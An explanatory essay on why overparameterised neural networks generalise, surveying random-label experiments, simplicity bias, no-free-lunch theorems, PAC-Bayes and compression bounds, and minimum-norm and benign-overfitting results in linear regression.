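# Why neural networks generalise, and whether they share a simplicity bias with the world

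## The puzzle and the proposed answer

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, people collect examples, each an input paired with the correct output (such as a photograph and the label "frog"), and an algorithm changes the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a random batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and repeats this many thousands of times.

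The goal of training a neural network is generalisation, which means correct output on inputs that were absent from the training data. A lookup table matches every training example but is useless for a new photograph. Many neural networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. They usually predict well, although by the usual reasoning of statistics such a model should pick up the accidents of its data and predict badly. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) takes up his question and finds that the field still has no agreed answer.

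A leading proposal is that neural networks favour simple functions among those that fit the data, and that the processes that produce real data are simple in a similar sense. To judge this proposal, we need to state the puzzle more exactly.

### What classical theory leads one to expect

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that asks when learning from a sample works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate, lay out its framework. An unknown probability distribution D produces pairs of inputs and labels. The training sample S holds m pairs drawn independently from D, and every new case is a further draw from the same D. For a classifier h, meaning any function from inputs to labels, the theory defines:

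- the training error L_S(h), the fraction of the m training examples on which h is wrong;
- the true risk L_D(h), the probability that h is wrong on a new draw from D;
- the generalisation gap, L_D(h) − L_S(h), the difference between the error on new inputs and the error on the training data.

Nobody can compute the true risk because D is unknown, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, which is the error on labelled examples kept out of training. A classifier can have a small gap and still perform badly. If it is wrong nine times in ten on both the training data and new data, its gap is zero.

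The central classical result depends on the capacity of the class of functions from which the algorithm chooses. Capacity is roughly the class's flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If it is low relative to m, then with high probability the training error is close to the true risk for every function in the class at once, and so for the function the algorithm returns. If the class contains a function for every possible labelling of the sample, the guarantee disappears. Some function in the class would then fit the sample perfectly whatever the labels were, so a training error of zero by itself carries no information about new cases.

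From this comes the textbook expectation. As capacity grows, test error first falls, because the class comes to include better functions, and then rises, because the chosen function increasingly fits noise. The rise is overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues are careful about the logical status of this picture: the theorem gives low-capacity classes a guarantee, and it does not prove that a high-capacity class must do badly. (In many systems test error in fact falls a second time as capacity grows further, a pattern called double descent.)

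Interpolation, the extreme case, means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new cases. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a true risk of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q however much data it has. Deep learning practitioners routinely interpolate, although the classical advice would be to stop short of a perfect fit.

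### The random-label experiment

The classical account could still hold if SGD can reach only a small set of the functions that a network with a million parameters can represent. The network's effective capacity would then be low, and the classical guarantee would apply. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training the same networks on the same images twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels.

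Their main data set was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, each 32 by 32 pixels. The images fall into ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. They used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same filters across the whole image. They also used two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All four networks have between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. They kept the optimiser settings the same when they changed the labels.

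| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
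| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network learned the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the test images, since random labels have no relation to the images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised, so the networks learned the remaining signal while memorising the random labels. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

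The columns on regularisers test a second possible explanation, that networks generalise because of regularisation. Regularisation is the standard remedy for excess capacity. It changes training to discourage complex solutions, even if the network then fits the training data less well. Weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout disables random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. (For the two MLPs, the "on" column refers to weight decay alone; for the other two networks, it refers to weight decay and cropping.) If this explanation were right, test accuracy should collapse when the regularisers are switched off. On CIFAR10 it fell by about five percentage points at most. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give 0.1%, and data augmentation alone raised accuracy back to 72.95%.

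Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. Inception still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR10 labels. The finding is that good generalisation does not depend on a regulariser preventing memorisation.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a small theorem that makes the ability to memorise less surprising. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, giving n distinct numbers x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Another n weights serve as thresholds, placed so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Hidden unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero for every example to the left of its threshold. Only the first unit is active on the first example, so the first output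 weight can fit that example. The second example activates the first two units, and the second output weight corrects its output without changing the first example's. Continuing along the line fits all n examples with n output weights. The theorem shows that such weights exist, and the experiment showed that SGD finds weights that fit the data in practice.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this rules out a small reachable set. If SGD could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labelling, including a random one. Random labels in ten classes force a test error of about 90%, so the training error would also have to be near 90%, but it was zero. SGD may still return functions of a special kind on true labels, because the labels determine which function it returns from the large reachable set. Sterkenburg and colleagues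 also report a caveat from Mikhail Belkin, a leading theorist of interpolation, that the experiment does not by itself exclude guarantees that depend on the particular data.

### Counting the functions that fit

Mingard and colleagues study a toy problem that shows how many functions a learner has to choose from. Each function reads seven bits and answers yes or no. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. One of them is the target function, the true rule that the learner is trying to recover.

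Suppose we now give the learner the correct answers for 64 of the inputs. This eliminates every function that is wrong on any of them but doesn't constrain the outputs for the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, still fit the training data perfectly. For each unseen input, exactly half of these functions output yes and half output no. A learner that picks among them uniformly at random is therefore right half the time on unseen inputs, whatever the target. More data does not change this for the inputs that remain unseen. Even after 127 examples, two functions are left, and they differ on the last input.

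Only about 83 million of the 2⁶⁴ functions get at least 58 of the 64 unseen inputs right, or roughly one in 220 billion. When the target is simple, trained networks in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues do much better than chance, so they cannot be picking uniformly from the 2⁶⁴. For CIFAR10, with ten classes and 10,000 held-out images, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the held-out images, each compatible with a perfect fit on the training set.

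A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the data equally well. Unlike regularisation in the sense above, which gives up some fit for lower complexity, an inductive bias can operate entirely among functions that fit perfectly. A learner needs an inductive bias to beat chance, but no bias suits every target, since by the no-free-lunch theorems all learners do equally badly on average over all possible targets. The puzzle about overparameterised networks is therefore which bias they have, and why it suits the problems people give them.

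### Measuring simplicity

The proposed answer is a simplicity bias, an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by a stated measure. The measure behind most versions of the proposal is Kolmogorov complexity. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f in a fixed programming language. For functions of a few bits it is convenient to list the outputs for all inputs in counting order and to ask for the shortest program that prints the list. Here are two functions of four bits, each a string of 16 outputs:

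- A: 0101010101010101
- B: 0110001110100101

String A represents the function "return the last bit", and a program can print it as "01, eight times". String B has no evident pattern, so the natural program for it contains the whole string. At 16 symbols the saving is trivial and depends heavily on the programming language. At 16 million symbols, the program for a string like A would be only a few digits longer, while the program for a patternless string would be millions of digits longer.

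A function chosen uniformly at random is practically never simple. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits but fewer than 2⁶⁴ programs shorter than 64 bits, so fewer than one function in 2⁶⁴ has a description that short.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but there is no way in general to prove that no shorter program exists. Experimenters therefore use computable stand-ins, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on how well a string compresses. One version reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases. It extends each phrase as long as the same run of symbols also starts at an earlier position, and ends the phrase at the first symbol that makes the run new. String A yields three phrases, 0 · 1 · 01010101010101, because everything after the second symbol repeats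 a run that started earlier. String B yields seven phrases, 0 · 1 · 10 · 001 · 1101 · 0010 · 1.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is an imperfect stand-in because it can miss a rule that takes one short sentence to state. For example, the parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. On four bits its outputs are 0110100110010110, which splits into 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0. That is seven phrases, as many as the patternless string has, so at this length the measure misses the regularity altogether.

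### Two claims, and a third that they need

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave an early, explicit statement of the two-part explanation in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Its two claims are logically independent.

The first claim is that, among the functions that fit the training data, an overparameterised network tends to arrive at those of low complexity. The second is that the target functions people actually ask networks to learn also have low complexity. Neither is enough alone. If networks had this bias but real targets were typical members of the space of all functions, the bias would not help, because typical functions are complex. Simple targets would not help a learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit the data. In the counting example, such a learner performs at chance even if the target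 is "return the last bit".

Valle Pérez and colleagues had stronger evidence for their claim about networks than for their claim about the world. They tested the first by drawing parameters at random and recording which functions the networks computed. They had no measurements for the second. They cited earlier arguments that real-world functions have structure, and remarked that complex functions may be less common in applications, which was a reasonable expectation in 2018.

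The two claims explain generalisation only if "simple" means the same thing in both. Parity, for example, has a short program, but changing any single input bit flips its output. A learner biased toward functions that change little when one input bit changes would fail in a world whose rules were mostly like parity, even though both the bias and the world could be called simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, the length of the shortest Boolean expression for a function, and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input. The measures correlated with one another and with the probability that a random network computes the function, but they captured different regularities. The paper left open which measure best captures the regularity of the real world.

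Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection from philosophy. They argue that in the classical theory, a theorem connects generalisation with the simplicity of a class of functions. They know of no comparable theorem for the newer explanations, which appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, a property that depends on the language of description. Calling these functions "simple" then makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler hypothesis. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers good generalisation from the bias of networks alone. It has less force against Mingard and colleagues, who name structured data as a separate ingredient, but even they need separate evidence for the claim about the world and the claim about a shared measure.

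### Three questions about generalisation

Arguments about why neural networks generalise often go wrong because people are answering different questions. Mingard and colleagues separate two of them. The first is why high-capacity models generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance on new data. The two-part explanation addresses this question. The second, which practitioners mostly care about, is why one network that already generalises does so better than another. Architecture, tuning and data augmentation are relevant to this second question.

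In the random-label study, with every regulariser off, the MLP with one hidden layer fits the true CIFAR10 labels perfectly and gets 50.51% of the test images right, where guessing gives 10%. Inception also fits perfectly and gets 85.75%. The MLP therefore beats chance by about 40 percentage points, and Inception beats the MLP by another 35. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe most of the improvements from practical tricks as a few per cent, which may hold for the tricks they have in mind but not for the choice of architecture. A preference for simplicity that both networks share cannot by itself explain the difference between them. Either the preference varies in strength or kind, or something else contributes to the difference.

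The remaining question is why a network should work under distribution shift, when new inputs come from a different process than the training data. Everything so far has assumed that both come from the same process. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption by defining generalising as doing well on fresh data from the same process. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but one that the puzzle of interpolation does not put in doubt.

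Generalisation often fails outside the laboratory. Suppose the cows in a collection of photographs almost always stand on grass. A function that detects cows and a function that detects grass may both fit the training set and score well on held-out photographs from the same collection, but the grass detector will miss a cow on a beach. Because low test error doesn't distinguish the two functions, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If grass is simpler to detect, a simplicity bias will favour the grass detector, even though it is the wrong function.

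## What generalisation theorems prove

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The most basic theorem about inductive bias is negative. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, each either tasty or not. A learner tastes six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right on both kinds under one labelling, right on exactly one under two labellings, and wrong on both under the last, so its average error is one half.

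The general proof applies to any learner, any training set and any unseen input x. We can pair each possible labelling of the unseen inputs with the labelling that differs from it only at x. Both leave the training data unchanged, so the learner makes the same prediction at x in both cases, and that prediction is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. The learner is therefore wrong at x for exactly half of all labellings.

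David Wolpert, who published the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the model that does best on held-out examples, as cross-validation does, has no better formal justification than choosing the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion because the average gives every labelling the same weight. Under that weighting, the label of the next input is a fair coin toss however many examples the learner has seen, so learning is impossible by assumption. Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that real problems favour their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to justify the uniform weighting and has not done so.

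A weaker result, that every learner fails on some problem another learner solves, needs no weighting of the problems. Since the average error is one half, some labelling gives the learner an error of at least one half, and another learner that always outputs that labelling makes no mistakes on it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses the match between a learner's bias and its problems as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. One vector describes the learner and the other how probable the targets are, and performance depends on how well the two align.

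The theorem does not show that real problems are arbitrary or rule out positive theorems about learning. A learner that ignores its data and calls every bowl tasty also has an average error of one half, but its error on a random sample of bowls is a fair estimate of its error on new ones. Positive theorems give conditions under which training error is informative about error on new data.

### Where uniform convergence breaks down

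The classical guarantee for low-capacity classes is called uniform convergence because it covers every function in the class at once. It is vacuous for a class that can fit random labels, meaning that it allows an error of 100%. After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to get a non-vacuous guarantee by restricting the class to functions that SGD finds, such as those whose parameters stay close to their starting values.

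In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that this repair can fail badly. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with one example per SGD step. As the number of examples m grew, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43. Two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the parameters moved farther from their starting values when there was more data to fit. Bounds that grow with m cannot explain why more data reduces test error, although these two behaved better with larger batches.

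They then constructed a problem in which no version of uniform convergence can work. Each input has two parts:

- A few coordinates carry the signal. They equal 2u for the class +1 and −2u for the class −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m.
- The other D coordinates hold random noise with a squared length of about 32, and D is much larger than m.

A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, so its weights end up as the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2mu, and the noise weights become the signed sum of the training examples' noise vectors.

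On a new input of class +1, the signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4 to the output. The noise contributes almost nothing, because in so many dimensions a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all those in the training set. The classifier is therefore right on almost every new input. On a training input of class +1, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the noise weights contain that input's noise vector. Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes this output to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies every altered example.

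Because the noise is symmetric, the altered data set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but excluding all the altered ones would exclude about half of all samples. The samples that remain therefore include some that a classifier with true risk near zero gets entirely wrong, so the best possible bound on the gap between true risk and error on the sample is close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm actually returns, all of which generalise almost perfectly.

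Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they added data. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple at a coarse scale but have tiny, data-specific irregularities, which rarely matter for new inputs but cause uniform convergence to fail. Their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation or prove that every real network behaves like their examples.

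### Deriving the Occam bound

The Occam bound gives each function its own guarantee, which is stronger for functions with shorter descriptions. If we fix a single function h before seeing the data, its mistakes on m independent examples are like m tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true risk L_D(h) exceeds the training error L_S(h) by more than ε is then at most e^(−2mε²).

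Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every function that training might have chosen. Fix a binary code in advance that gives each function its own codeword, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. Write L(h) for the length of h's codeword in bits. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all functions is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Now allow the guarantee for h to fail with probability δ · 2^(−L(h)). The failure probabilities of all the functions then add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ · 2^(−L(h)) and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function at once,

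L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Here is the square-root term for m = 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

| Length of the description | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| 430 bits | 0.05 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 173,000 bits (about 22 kilobytes) | 1.00 |
| 32 million bits (a million parameters of 32 bits each) | 13.6 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound in the last row rules nothing out. The guarantee is useful for a million-parameter network only if the function it computes also has a much shorter description.

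The bound also correctly gives no guarantee when a network memorises random labels. There are 10^60,000 ways to give 60,000 images one of ten labels each, so singling one out takes about 199,000 bits. For nearly all random labellings, a network that fits every label therefore needs a description of about that length, which makes the gap term larger than 1.

The proof assumes nothing about the codeword lengths except that they satisfy Kraft's inequality. A code could give a patternless function a ten-bit codeword, and the bound would hold for that function too. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the theorem with an arbitrary prior P(h) in place of 2^(−L(h)). The prior need not be true or play any part in training. If it suits the problem badly, the bound is loose but still valid. Mingard and colleagues note that a prior spread evenly over a finite class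 gives the textbook bound for that class. For the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, each function has a codeword length of 128 bits under this prior. With 64 independent training examples, the gap term is then 0.85, which is larger than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the same reasoning to a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over functions. If P is a prior fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average true risk under Q is at most the average training error under Q plus

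√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q departs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the resulting bound is close to the Occam bound. The divergence is smaller when Q spreads over many functions that fit about equally well, because no bits are needed to specify which of them the learner uses.

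Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound of this kind for deep networks in 2017, an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained a bound for ImageNet by compressing trained networks. They bounded the error at 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes, and called their bounds far from tight.

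Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved the compression. They start from random parameters θ₀ and train only a short vector w, which a fixed random matrix M turns into changes to all the parameters: θ = θ₀ + Mw. Then they round the entries of w to a few learned values and encode the result in as few bits as they can, counting the bits for their choice of settings as well. The length of this code is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the network, given θ₀ and M, and it goes into a tighter variant of the PAC-Bayes bound. The best MNIST network shrank to 0.38 kilobytes. Their bounds on the error, each with 95% confidence, were:

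| Data set | Error of random guessing | Bound, prior fixed before seeing any training data | Bound, prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the much tighter bounds in the last column explain little. To get them, they train a network on part of the training data, centre the prior on that network, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. Nearly all the learning goes into the prior, and the bound does not constrain that part, so the result is close to an ordinary check on held-out data. The bounds with a fixed prior cover all the learning, but they are far above the errors that practitioners observe. In the random-label study, Inception without regularisers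 misclassified about 14% of the CIFAR10 test images, while the fixed-prior bound here is 58.2%.

The absolute size of the bound is less informative than how it changed when Lotfi and colleagues altered the data. With shuffled labels, the bound rose to 100% at every length of w. On normal CIFAR10 images, a convolutional network compressed better than an MLP with the same 500,000 parameters, but it lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local structure that convolution exploits. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better on rotated digits. Description length therefore depends on how well the network matches the data, as the two-part explanation requires.

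Lotfi and colleagues also state limits to their results. Their bounds give better guarantees for networks with fewer parameters, but larger networks tend to generalise better in practice. The bounds apply to the compressed networks, and it is an open question how to extend them to ordinary ones. A short description is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

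### A bound from the network's own prior

In a compression bound, the researcher chooses the code. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) instead uses a prior that comes from the network itself. This prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. The bound depends on the marginal likelihood P(S), which is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training sample S perfectly.

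The main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose that a learner draws a function at random from those that fit, in proportion to P(f). A function with a true risk above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over samples, the bad functions that happen to fit therefore hold at most (1 − ε)^m of the prior probability. If P(S) is much larger than this, bad functions are a small share of those that fit, and the learner will probably avoid them. The resulting guarantee is roughly

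−ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/P(S)) / m,

with some smaller terms for the confidence level.

If the prior is uniform and there are two possible labels, a sample of m distinct inputs has P(S) = 2^(−m), and the formula gives ε = 1/2, the no-free-lunch value for a learner with no bias. If the network's bias raises P(S) to e^(−0.1m), the formula gives an error of about 9.5%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, varying the size of the training set and, for MNIST and CIFAR10, corrupting some of the labels. The bound was non-vacuous and followed the changes in true error across data sets and architectures, and as the training set grew. Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that, for large training sets, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible bound of its type if the error falls as a power of the training set size, as it usually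 does in practice.

The bound does not capture the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser. It cannot capture the optimiser's effect because the argument replaces training with a random draw, and only experiments can show whether SGD resembles such a draw. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe their results on computational efficiency and mathematical rigour as promising but not conclusive. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) also gives reason for caution about the wider link between marginal likelihood and generalisation. It confirms that a higher marginal likelihood can yield a stronger formal guarantee, but finds only limited connections between the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks and either marginal likelihood or generalisation.

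### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson, a co-author of the compression study, thinks the bounds remove most of the mystery. He argues that a learner generalises well if it combines a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for compressible ones, and that decades-old theory already shows why. His example is a high-degree polynomial, Σ wⱼxʲ, with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient, where γ > 1. The penalty is larger for higher powers, so the polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one. Given pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits that too. Networks do much the same in the random-label experiment, and he concludes that understanding them never required "rethinking generalization".

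The polynomial shows that flexible models other than neural networks can also predict well. But its preference for low powers comes from an explicit penalty. Networks generalise even without explicit regularisers, so the source of their preference still needs an explanation. The bounds do not establish that networks prefer compressible functions or that real data suit this preference. Wilson cites experiments by Goldblum and colleagues (2024) for both claims.

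Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern simple classes, not simple functions, and they apply this objection to Wilson's account too. If someone lists a thousand patternless functions before seeing the data, the guarantee is as good as it would be for a thousand simple ones. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but the class has infinite capacity. Compression bounds do apply to single functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. They regard this as an assumption about the learning problem that leaves an explanatory gap.

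The derivation of the Occam bound supports much of this. At most 2^L functions can have codewords of L bits, so a function with a short codeword belongs to a small set fixed in advance, and the guarantee comes from the size of that set. Swapping the codewords of a simple function and a patternless one would also swap their guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore classify Wilson's theorem as a version of structural risk minimisation, a classical method that adds a complexity penalty to the training error.

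However, Lotfi and colleagues computed their bound from a short description that they had found to fit MNIST, so they did not have to assume that one existed. Finding one is very informative, because codewords of up to 10,000 bits can describe at most one in 2^50,000 of the ways to put two labels on 60,000 images. Given a short description that fits, the guarantee requires no premise about the world except independent sampling. The bound does not explain why such descriptions exist for real data or why training leads to them.

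When one fixed network is tested on 10,000 fresh labelled images, the same inequality applies without the description-length term and puts the true risk at most about 0.012 above the test error with 95% confidence. This guarantee is much tighter than a compression bound, but it does not explain why the network generalises. A compression bound comes closer to an explanation because it identifies a property of the trained network, its short description, that is sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

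The figures support Wilson less than his summary suggests. He calls the bounds surprisingly tight and cites 16.6% for CIFAR10. That number comes from a prior fitted to part of the training data, an approach the compression study rejects as an explanation of generalisation. With a fixed prior, the bound is 58.2%.

The bounds also cover somewhat different networks from those in the original puzzle, which fit all their training data. The compression method allows some training error in exchange for a shorter description. The best ImageNet network took up 46.3 kilobytes, and for 1.28 million images the Occam formula then gives a gap term of about 0.32. Since the error bound is about 94%, the compressed network must have misclassified more than half of its own training images. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask whether Wilson's account amounts to regularisation, and in this case it plainly does.

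A guarantee for a compressed network may not explain why the original succeeds, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows. Setting the classifier's noise weights to zero leaves few parameters and a good guarantee. The original classifier predicts just as well, but its noise weights store details of every training example, and no bound based on uniform convergence can give it a useful guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous for it.

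Sterkenburg and colleagues' point about language is a weaker objection to the marginal-likelihood bound, because the architecture and the distribution of its random parameters fix the prior. A theorist therefore cannot make a function look simple by choosing a convenient code. But this prior only measures how likely a network with random parameters is to produce a function. Experiments are needed to determine whether the functions with high prior probability also have low Kolmogorov complexity. The theorems also do not explain why real targets should be among those functions, which depends on the world or on how people assemble data sets.

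## Models simple enough to solve exactly

For linear regression and some models built on it, theorists can calculate both the function that training selects and its error on new data. A generalisation bound doesn't show which preference training produces, because it holds whatever preference the learner has.

### Gradient descent finds the smallest solution

Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and one training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. The model outputs w₁ + 2w₂, so it fits the example whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many settings satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

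Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the parameters by the step size times the remaining error times the input. Every change is therefore a multiple of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, training goes as follows:

| Step | Parameters | Output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 | 0.625 |
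| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |

The limit, (1, 2), is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose coordinates have the smallest sum of squares. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1). Since (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), the sum of squares is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0.

The same argument works for any number of examples and parameters. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, so parameters that start at zero stay in the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums. Only one exact fit lies in that span. If there were two, their difference would lie in the span and also be perpendicular to every training input, and only the zero vector is both. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the labels form a vector y, this solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

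Wilson's polynomial needed an explicit penalty to prefer low powers, but here the preference comes from the algorithm and its starting point. If training starts at (2, −1), which also gives an output of 0, the same steps lead to (3, 1) instead.

A solution with a small norm is not necessarily a simple function. In the example, the input's second feature is twice as large as the first and contributes 4 of the 5 units of output. The minimum-norm solution relies on large features because they can change the output with small weights. This helps only when the large features are the informative ones.

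### When fitting the noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. Consider 1,000 training examples whose inputs have two kinds of features:

- 10 strong features with variance 1, which determine the label up to noise of variance σ²;
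- 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001, which have nothing to do with the label.

The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The solution can absorb an error e on one training example by adding e/10 times that example's weak part to its weights, which barely affects the output on any other example. Together, the corrections for all 1,000 examples add only about 0.01σ² to the expected squared error on a new input.

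The minimum-norm solution learns the signal through the strong features and fits the noise with the weak ones, because this keeps the sum of squared weights small. A weight of 1 on a strong feature adds 1 to the sum. The weak features could also store a signal of variance 1 separately for every example, but that would be memorisation without learning and would add about 1,000/10 = 100.

Bartlett and colleagues' general condition concerns the covariance of the inputs. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions after the first k, they define two effective ranks:

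- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If all the remaining eigenvalues are equal, both ranks simply count them. Let m be the number of training examples and k* the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of m. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

σ² ( k*/m + m/R_{k*} )

to the expected squared error. Overfitting is benign if both terms tend to zero as m grows and r₀/m does too, which keeps the signal intact. In the example, k* is 10, R_{k*} is 100,000 and r₀ is 20, so all three ratios are at most 0.02.

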